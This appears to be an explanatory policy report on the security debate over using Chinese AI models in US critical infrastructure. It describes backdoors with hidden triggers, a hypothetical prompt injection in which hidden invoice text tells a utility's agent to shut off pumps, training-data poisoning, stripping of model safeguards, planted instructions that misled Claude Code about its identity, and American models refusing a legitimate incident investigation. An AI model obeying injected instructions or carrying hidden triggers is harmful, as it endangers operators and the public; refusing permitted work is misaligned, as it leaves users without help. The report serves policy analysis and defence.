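# Security Risks of Building Critical Infrastructure on Chinese AI Models

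## How Chinese AI models enter critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power, water, telecoms, finance and hospitals. Their operators buy software from the same market as everyone else, and more and more of that software contains AI models, some of them Chinese. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees urged the federal government to keep Chinese-developed models out of high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Supporters of such a ban argue that the Chinese state could compel a developer to make its model behave harmfully. Opponents argue that a company can test a published model and run it under its own control, and that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its safety.

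### Weights, hosting and renamed models

An AI language model is a program built around a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. No engineer chooses the individual values. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. The file of weights contains no instructions that a person could read. Anyone with a copy of it and powerful enough computers can run the model.

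Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell a hosted service. The customer sends a question over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and computers that the customer does not control send back an answer. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though usually without the training data or code. A business that runs the downloaded weights on computers it controls is self-hosting.

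The same Chinese model is often available both as a service hosted by its developer and as downloadable weights. In a common arrangement between the two, an American firm downloads the weights, runs them on American servers and rents out access. Its customers still use a hosted service, but their questions go to the American firm rather than the Chinese developer.

Companies often change a model after downloading it. Suppose a business wants a model that writes up customer calls in its house style. Its engineers take the published weights, train them further on a few thousand of the company's own examples and save the result, which is a derivative model. Much of what the original learned survives, faults included, but the new model can carry any name its makers like, and somebody else may build on it in turn. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China,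 put the number of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models at over 100,000 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner in the investigation, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complain that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. (Distillation is something else: a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and never touches the other's weights. The chairmen accuse major Chinese developers of doing this to American models.)

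How much damage a bad model can do depends a good deal on what it can reach. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or change settings in other systems, then read the result and pick its next step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study by a marketplace through which developers reach many different models, compares the two patterns of use. Customers' access keys that behaved like agents used a tool in 80% of requests in October, against 1% for keys that behaved like people typing. Their conversations averaged 112 turns instead of 6, with a median gap of 8.5 seconds between requests. A person may be watching, as OpenRouter points out, but hardly anyone could check every step at that pace. By November agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on the platform, up from 19% in December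 2025. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which the industry measures and bills use.)

### Who makes the models, and how many US companies use them

Five Chinese developers come up repeatedly in the American debate. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM and is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. MiniMax makes models under its own name. Tencent and Xiaomi also have popular open-weight models. By July 2026, Chinese companies' models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages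 open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Chinese models receive most of what US companies spend on open-source models, but only a small share of what they spend on all models. *2026* (2026), an annual report on business AI from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts open-source models at 4% of companies' model spending and 19% of the tokens they use. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, gives more detail from the same survey, for which the polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers in September 2026. Chinese models received 89% of the spending on open models: 61% went to Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to GLM and 3% to Qwen, in rounded figures. Llama, from the American company Meta, received 7%. Since open models account for 4% of all model spending, the Chinese share of the total is roughly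 3.6%.

That understates their use. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens in Menlo's data, against about $0.70 for closed ones, so a dollar buys about five times as many tokens. A company that downloads a model may pay its developer nothing. This helps explain why Qwen has only a 3% share despite its 100,000 derivatives.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* draws on payments by the company's business customers. Ramp treats payments to model-serving platforms, which rent out access to open models, as its best proxy for Chinese and open-source adoption. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used one of these platforms, up from 4.5% in January, and the July figure was 6.1%, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The proxy includes open models from any country and excludes companies that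 self-host. Businesses using these platforms had a median AI bill of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for the median business that spends on AI.

Six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens processed on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, more than half (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). However, OpenRouter's customers are spread around the world, and the count excludes developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and all self-hosted models. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. According to the House committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026), but that figure doesn't distinguish a hobbyist's download from a bank's.

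Two other figures in circulation are less reliable. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes an April 2026 letter in which the chairmen wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The quoted passage names no source. The newsletter Memorandum describes almost the same rise on OpenRouter alone, from near zero to nearly 30% in some weeks, so the "global" figure may well describe one marketplace. The other figure is that 80% of American start-ups run on Chinese models. According to Memorandum, Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, was estimating the odds only for start-ups that already use open-weight models, a much smaller group.

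Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar do not dispute that companies have sensible reasons for choosing Chinese models. Their letter to DoorDash, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), lists competitive performance, lower cost, easier customisation and less reliance on a few closed suppliers.

### Known users

The best-documented cases are the three companies that the House committees investigated. One is Airbnb, whose chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025) reports. Airbnb has since told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about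 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no contract with any Chinese developer and has paid none, IANS reports.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool that writes and edits code. Its flagship model, Composer 2, came out in March 2026 and is derived from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anysphere was selling Composer 2 under its own brand, and the public learned of the connection only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

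DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has the widest range of models. Its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Public accounts are less specific about what DoorDash uses the models for. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses together as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and the inventory work is presumably DoorDash's.

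None of the three runs a power grid, a waterworks, a phone network or a hospital. There is little public information about those sectors, and the adoption figures above lump all industries together. The one named company in finance is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that it made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. The work it moved to them was routine code review and document summarising, not moving customers' money. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that utilities will, "as always", put low cost ahead of security. He may be right, but this is a forecast about utilities in general, not a report of one that uses a Chinese model.

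The company cases suggest three ways a Chinese model could enter a utility. The utility's own engineers might download one, as DoorDash's did, and the utility would at least know it was using one. The utility might buy a customer-service or maintenance product built on a renamed derivative of a Chinese model. Or a contractor might write the utility's software with a tool like Cursor, and the plant would then run code generated by a Chinese model, but not the model itself.

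### Separate risks

People have several different concerns about using Chinese models in infrastructure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In one hypothetical case, a water utility's control room uses an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model to read maintenance emails, write work orders and adjust the pump schedule.

The most serious concern is state compulsion, in which the Chinese government uses law or pressure to make a developer alter a model before release. The developer might add a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately built into a model that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. At the water utility, the agent could run the pumps faultlessly for two years and then shut them down when it reads a certain phrase in a routine weather bulletin.

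An ordinary criminal might get the same result from a model that nobody had tampered with. Agents read material from strangers, and a model with weak defences may follow instructions hidden in that material. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. For example, a criminal could send a utility a fake invoice with white text on a white background that tells the agent to switch off the pumps, and the agent could obey. The developer would have built a model that was too easy to fool, without intending the attack. Models from any country can have this weakness, to different degrees.

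Censorship affects what a model writes, so it can do harm even when every machine works normally. The chairmen's April letter cites reports that Chinese models follow Communist Party positions on politically sensitive topics. If the utility's security manager asked for a briefing on foreign hackers who attack waterworks, and the model left out every group with links to China, the manager would prepare without accounting for those groups.

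Whether user data reaches China depends mostly on where the model runs. If an engineer at a utility pastes a map of the pipe network into a Chinese company's chatbot app, the map goes to computers that the company controls. According to IANS, the House committees accept that running the model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

Operators could also lose access to Chinese models or their updates. According to the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open source and "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that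 the government has not yet decided how to balance them. If the water utility relied on a service hosted in China, it could lose its agent overnight. If it had downloaded the weights, it would keep its current model but might not get a newer version, and would have to find a replacement as the model became outdated.

Attackers who use Chinese models as tools pose a separate problem. In late September and early October 2026, an intruder breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. A gang could use the same tool to find an unpatched server at a water utility, and it would work just as well if the utility used only American models or no AI at all.

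## The case for keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure

### OpenAI's warning

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered on 13 March. Its vice-president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that there was "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, as with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. DeepSeek, he explained, "could be compelled by the CCP to manipulate its models to cause harm". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

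Lehane gave no example of such manipulation and cited nothing to show that it was likely. In the same paragraph he also complained that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that its models are more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and other crimes. The only outside evidence he linked to there was a blog post by Cisco, the network-equipment company, on the security of DeepSeek's and other reasoning models, which seems meant to support the complaint about crime.

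OpenAI's actual requests were fairly modest. It wanted the government to evaluate foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", as one task of a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. In a separate plan for exporting American AI, it proposed sorting countries into three tiers, with allies and other states that commit to "democratic AI principles" at the top. Data centres in top-tier countries might have to meet security conditions. For example, OpenAI suggested banning Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

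OpenAI wrote that the conditions "could include" a ban on Chinese models, had in mind data centres in favoured countries, and gave the purpose as protecting American intellectual property. This is narrower than the general ban that some press reports described at the time. The broader reading may have arisen because the grammar leaves it unclear whether OpenAI meant every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy and create risks. OpenAI proposed no rule for American power companies or waterworks, although its warning concerned these users. It did want a worldwide ban on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips", which is mostly hardware.

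A week earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic (2025) had answered the same White House request with a different concern about DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that Anthropic focused on biosecurity, particularly on how readily DeepSeek's R1 model gave out information about biological weapons. In a written question after a June 2025 hearing, printed in U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Haley Stevens wrote that in Anthropic's tests R1 rarely refused such questions, even when the wording was clearly malicious, while American models such as Anthropic's Claude consistently refused.

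Anthropic was describing the danger of people misusing a model, which would be just as great if R1 were American. Keeping R1 out of a water utility would not reduce that danger, because someone planning a poisoning can download the weights at home. Anthropic had tests to cite and OpenAI did not, but those tests do not support OpenAI's conclusion about infrastructure.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at the June hearing that the main intervention his company could find in systems like DeepSeek's was "making their systems conform to CCP doctrine". If he is right, these developers adjust their models to suit the Party, at least in what the models write about politics.

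Other respondents had different priorities. Just Security compares submissions from Google, the Business Roundtable, the research organisation MITRE, the Center for Democracy & Technology and several others, and treats them as answers to the broader question of how the government could advance American technological leadership without stifling innovation.

### From sabotage to theft

Over the next eighteen months American accusations against Chinese developers became much more detailed. Most of the detail, however, concerned something other than sabotage.

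In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security." The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company, and that it covertly slants its answers to match Chinese Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee also found that DeepSeek very probably built its model by unlawfully distilling American ones, and that it appears to use advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that now fall under US export restrictions.

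The committee had some evidence for this. According to CyberScoop, American industry leaders told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts with leading US AI services. CyberScoop also describes DeepSeek's place in a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou. When the committee wrote that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its results, it meant censorship and propaganda, which would matter to a utility that asked for a briefing on Chinese hackers but would not stop its pumps. The finding is easy to misread because OpenAI had used the same verb a month before to describe a developer secretly making its model do damage.

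OpenAI's memo to the same committee, dated 12 February 2026, accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories through distillation, and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds that, by OpenAI's account, the copying had continued throughout the past year, while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model.

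In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation took up the accusation in a public advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

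The agencies describe how Chinese developers distill American models that are not offered in China. A developer buys premium subscriptions in bulk and shares them among its teams, or goes through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that disguise where requests come from. It then sends enormous numbers of questions and collects the answers, along with the model's written-out reasoning where it can get it. If an American company blocks one route, the software automatically switches to another. Distilling on this scale saves the developer time and money. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also write that MiniMax planted instructions in its requests to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

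In the advisory, the agencies write that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was public until later in 2025. The agencies most likely made a careless mistake in the end date. This hardly weakens the general charge, which covers six companies and dozens of models.

Distillation transfers abilities from an American model to a Chinese one, but it is not evidence of sabotage. A developer could distill on a vast scale without planting a backdoor, or plant one without copying anyone. The agencies' executive summary alleges no backdoors, and the three immediate steps it recommends are all for American AI companies that want to protect their models, with no advice for utilities that run Chinese ones.

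The advisory is relevant to a utility assessing its supplier, since a company that hides behind resellers and false identities to break a rival's terms of use may not be candid with its customers either. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Mahmood, a witness before the Select Committee in April 2026, made a much stronger claim in describing an "illicit, state-backed campaign", since a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered it.

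Distillation is another reason to expect weak safeguards in a model, even if the Chinese government has no involvement with it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in a memo before the September advisory that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols, ASIS International reports. The copy may then have the original's skills without its refusals of harmful requests.

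(The agencies' own countermeasures could complicate matters. They advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copying pays off less. If that works, some faults in a future Chinese model may have come from an American company.)

### The joint House report

When the two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026, they emphasized the risk to infrastructure. Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build on Chinese models "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Neither company runs critical infrastructure itself.

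When the chairmen published their findings as *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November, the emphasis had moved to economic dependence. The official summary, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". It describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them.

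Two of the five findings are that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, in ways that are hard to track, and that they find few American models that match them. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees looked at.

In their next finding, the chairmen repeat the distillation charge and add that American firms help their own competitors. They cite a Forbes report that US data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. They then argue that Beijing gives models away to make other countries dependent. They quote the State Council, China's cabinet, which has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who have written of combining cheap technology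 exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the developers keep selling at a loss.

Only the fifth finding is about what the models might do. The chairmen write that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, while their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This careful wording covers both deliberate backdoors and accidental flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

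Bot Mutiny describes two kinds of evidence under this finding. First, independent researchers found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the request mentions a politically sensitive topic. This result is odd, and worrying for a utility whose contractors use such a model, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended it. The second kind of evidence concerns hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and an American AI developer judged that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Removing its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Attackers could use such a model against a power company regardless of which models the company runs itself.

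The committees also searched Chinese military procurement records. A July tender for a cyber-training facility required DeepSeek, according to IANS, and a separate military project called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The chairmen pointed out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But the tenders show the army as a customer, which does not necessarily give it any say in what goes into the weights.

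The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so they may know of evidence they cannot publish. Their proposals are narrower than their rhetoric might suggest. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen favoured "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". In November they proposed keeping Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure functions, but not out of American business altogether.

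### The argument in five premises

Put together from these documents, the case runs as follows:

1. The Chinese state can compel a developer to alter a model.
2. It has a motive to do so, or could acquire one.
3. The alteration could escape the buyer's notice.
4. In critical infrastructure the harm would be very large.
5. Operators who have built a model into their systems need a long time to remove it.

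Therefore operators should keep Chinese models out from the start, without waiting for someone to catch one misbehaving.

The first three premises describe only what could happen, so this is an argument about expected harm, in which a small chance of disaster may outweigh a certain saving on software. Its supporters have to show that the chance is more than negligible, but not that any existing model contains a backdoor. Neither OpenAI's submission nor the chairmen's five findings include an estimate of that chance.

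**Compulsion.** OpenAI asserts this premise without supporting it, and mentions Chinese legal requirements only in connection with user data. The April 2025 DeepSeek report comes closer to evidence because it describes censorship, in which developers change a model's behavior to satisfy the state. But censorship is a public rule for the whole industry, which is very different from a secret order to damage a foreign water system. In the joint report, the chairmen document state funding and state shareholders, which are grounds for suspecting influence, but they only assert that the developers "answer to Beijing". On this point, the September advisory offers only the government's awareness of distillation. This part of the argument relies heavily on Chinese statutes, which need to be examined separately.

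**Motive.** The argument assumes that the Party has a motive for sabotage. OpenAI describes a Party determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, which is a motive for competing. The best evidence is in the joint report, which cites Chinese statements about binding foreign users to Chinese technology. But these suggest that China wants other countries to depend on its models, and it would lose a great deal if it were caught tampering with one. In a war it might care much less about its customers, so the argument is most plausible in that case. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that even without sabotage, wide adoption gives the Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

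**Concealment.** OpenAI's request that the government test for backdoors implies that they may exist and that an ordinary buyer might miss them, but it offers no evidence of either. It also implies that a good enough test could find some of them. The joint report supports the premise with the research on insecure code. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese models repeatedly wrote code with exploitable flaws that standard scanners missed, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. None of the models it tested wrote a backdoor into the code. An article in War on the Rocks argues that models with tens of billions of parameters are too large to inspect for anomalies, and cites an experiment in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to create a backdoor in a mid-sized model.

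So it is technically possible to conceal a backdoor, but as of August 2026 nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World. Supporters of exclusion can correctly reply that a well-made backdoor would go undetected. But nothing would be found if there were no backdoors either, so the lack of documented cases is not evidence that Chinese models contain them.

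Hardly anyone disputes that sabotage of a power grid would be grave, and the documents mostly take it for granted. But the harm depends on what a model can reach, and OpenAI wrote of "critical infrastructure" without distinguishing a model that summarises complaints from an agent that sets pump speeds. The chairmen do distinguish high-risk functions from others, but the three companies they studied in depth perform none of them. In July 2026, members of both committees took part in a war game that covered infrastructure resilience, but it dealt with threats from outside the utility, namely AI-enabled cyberattacks and China obtaining models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

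The chairmen argue from the example of Huawei that Chinese models would be slow to remove. Congress eventually had to pay $5 billion to "rip and replace" equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Their evidence about AI models is mixed, since DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. A waterworks would probably take longer, because it has to test any change to a control system before relying on it, but the committees' case studies don't include one. If sabotage came without warning, even a quick replacement would come too late to prevent the damage.

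There is therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers copy American models, censor their own and receive help from the state. The central claim, that Beijing could and would make a developer sabotage a model, is an inference from those facts. That inference might be enough to justify keeping Chinese models out of a control room, where a plausible threat can justify paying more for a trusted supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to keep Qwen out of a customer-service desk.

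### The commercial-interest objection

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if a rule stopped American companies from using Chinese models, because at least some of that business would go to them. Chinese open-weight models can be cheaper than the two companies' products and perform nearly as well, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

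OpenAI listed its request for global bans on Chinese AI hardware among ways to "expand market share" in favoured countries. It also cited China in support of several unrelated requests. It sought relief from state AI laws, partly because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted work, warning that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data while American companies had no fair-use protection, "the race for AI is effectively over". This pattern may lead readers to wonder whether the warning about infrastructure also uses China as a convenient argument for what OpenAI wants.

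Those who warn against using Chinese models may stand to profit from the warning, but it could still be correct. Companies that use these models also have a financial interest, since they save a good deal of money by doing so, and that alone does not refute their reasons.

A company's motives matter little when others can check its claim. Other laboratories can download R1 and test whether it answers questions about biological weapons, as Anthropic says it does. OpenAI gave no test, document or example to support its statement about compulsion, so readers who accept it are relying on a company's judgement of its competitor and should give it less weight.

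The House chairmen have no models to sell, yet they have reached similar conclusions. The remedy they press hardest, federal computing power for developers of cheap American open-weight models, would create new competition for OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of their evidence came from the American AI industry. The April 2025 report opens with a quotation from an American AI executive, and its account of DeepSeek's false identities came from industry leaders. For the November report, the committees consulted frontier AI developers, one of which supplied the comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview, an American model then considered too dangerous for general release.

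Government agencies have since publicly backed two of the companies' claims. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI endorsed the distillation accusation in detail. None of these agencies has publicly given comparable support to the claim that Beijing could order a developer to sabotage its model.

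## The case against excluding models by country of origin

Opponents of an origin rule can accept that Beijing might order sabotage. Some argue that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so an operator can manage the risk regardless of who made the model. Others want every model to meet the same security standard and would rely on tests to keep out unsafe ones. The first group would advise a water utility to download the model and run it on a closed network, while the second would advise it to ask for the test results.

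### Control by the operator

The best-known defence of open weights is a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which describes open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Lichtenberg (2026) reported on 24 July 2026 that 25 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Some US officials were then reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including DoorDash and Coinbase, which both use Chinese models. OpenAI also signed, sixteen months after it had warned against building on DeepSeek. The letter defends open weights in general and never mentions China, so OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind.

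The signatories argue that a company with its own copy of the weights keeps control of its data, can test and adapt the model, and doesn't become locked into one supplier. They also admit that nobody can take back weights after release, and that the original developer no longer controls them. They count this as a risk, but it is the main attraction for an operator worried about Beijing, because officials can't reach the operator's copy by pressuring a developer who has no access to it.

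Suppose a water utility downloads a Chinese model in March, tests it and runs it on a machine with no internet connection. In December the utility will still be running the same file, whatever orders the Chinese government has given since. The supplier of a hosted model could replace it at any time. The utility's engineers can also train their copy further, and they decide which pumps and email accounts it can access.

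Some supporters of restrictions accept much of this. Daniel Remler, who wrote the CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI, agrees in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China, and that Beijing cannot tamper with it through an API. He thinks this "is not enough", because the downloaded copy keeps its political slant and its security flaws.

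The letter's word "inspect" is also too strong, since nobody can read the weights, but an operator can test its own copy as often as it likes, in ways that a hosted service might refuse. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says that some providers of closed models give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics can study open models instead.

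The example that defenders of open weights now cite most comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026 it was investigating what an intruder had done inside its systems, which meant feeding real attack commands to an AI model. The leading American models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Agents built on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and identified which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this took hours instead of the usual days, and that the analysis sent no sensitive data outside the company.

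The case is good evidence that a self-hosted Chinese model can be useful and keep data private. It is weaker evidence about the risk of sabotage, because GLM-5.2 was reading logs, not operating machinery, and its users could check the results. Hugging Face also has an interest in the success of open models, and so does Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and "enable sovereignty", according to The State of AI.

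A fixed file protects the utility only while the utility keeps using it. Models improve quickly, and a new version contains whatever its developer has trained into it since the last one, so the engineers would have to test again. A utility that rents the model from an American hosting firm also depends on that firm's arrangement with the developer. Remler points out that under Kimi K3's licence, a firm that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, on terms the firm's customers might never see.

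### What Chinese developers and officials have answered

Chinese developers give a commercial reason for publishing their weights. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the company had to be open for now if it wanted people to use its models. Uren takes him to mean that companies publish partly to contribute to research and partly to win acceptance overseas. Li's remark sounds like an admission that many foreigners would hesitate to use a Chinese company's closed service.

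The same company made a stronger argument in June 2026, when it launched GLM-5.2 the day after a US government order led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, and cited the order as evidence that customers cannot rely on American AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the company's shares rose 33%.

The Chinese government has long presented AI as a public good for humankind. Xi Jinping, who wants AI to be both open and controllable, urged a conference audience in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a compromise in which developers release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.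 Such a review might reassure foreign buyers who fear that criminals will misuse a model, but it might worry those who fear tampering, because officials would have examined the model before anyone abroad could download it.

In these statements, Li and Xi explained why China publishes models, and Z.ai pointed out that the US government can be unreliable too. None of them answered OpenAI's charge that the Chinese state could compel a developer to alter a model.

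### One standard for every model

Several prominent opponents of a ban are harsh critics of China. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American Enterprise Institute fellow and former State Department adviser on China, expects the risks of Chinese models to exceed those of TikTok. Yet in his War on the Rocks article on auditing models, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he calls an outright ban "unenforceable in practice and deeply damaging to the U.S. developer ecosystem". Dozens of sites offer copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and customers can route requests to a Chinese service through intermediaries. A ban broad enough to work would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no ties to Chinese security services.

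Fedasiuk regards tampering in the AI supply chain as a problem with the technology more than a problem with China. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. A ban on Chinese models would not protect a utility that downloaded an American model someone else had altered and re-uploaded.

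He would have the Commerce Department require sites like Hugging Face to document where models come from and to scan them for known signs of poisoning. NIST could certify model weights, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. American cloud companies could limit their offerings to models that reach a minimum score on standard safety tests, such as those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST body that evaluates AI models. AI services would have to disclose where they process customers' data, and Congress would begin to settle who is liable for distributing a poisoned model.

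Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar position for a different reason. Critics had accused his company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and in July 2026 he replied in a statement for Anthropic that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, and he thinks American businesses' use of Chinese models has no bearing on that. He adds that a ban on business use would not stop criminals.

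Amodei also disputes part of the open letter. The signatories argue that wide access to models helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, but he thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will benefit more, especially in biology, where a weapon could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. He would settle the question by testing models before release.

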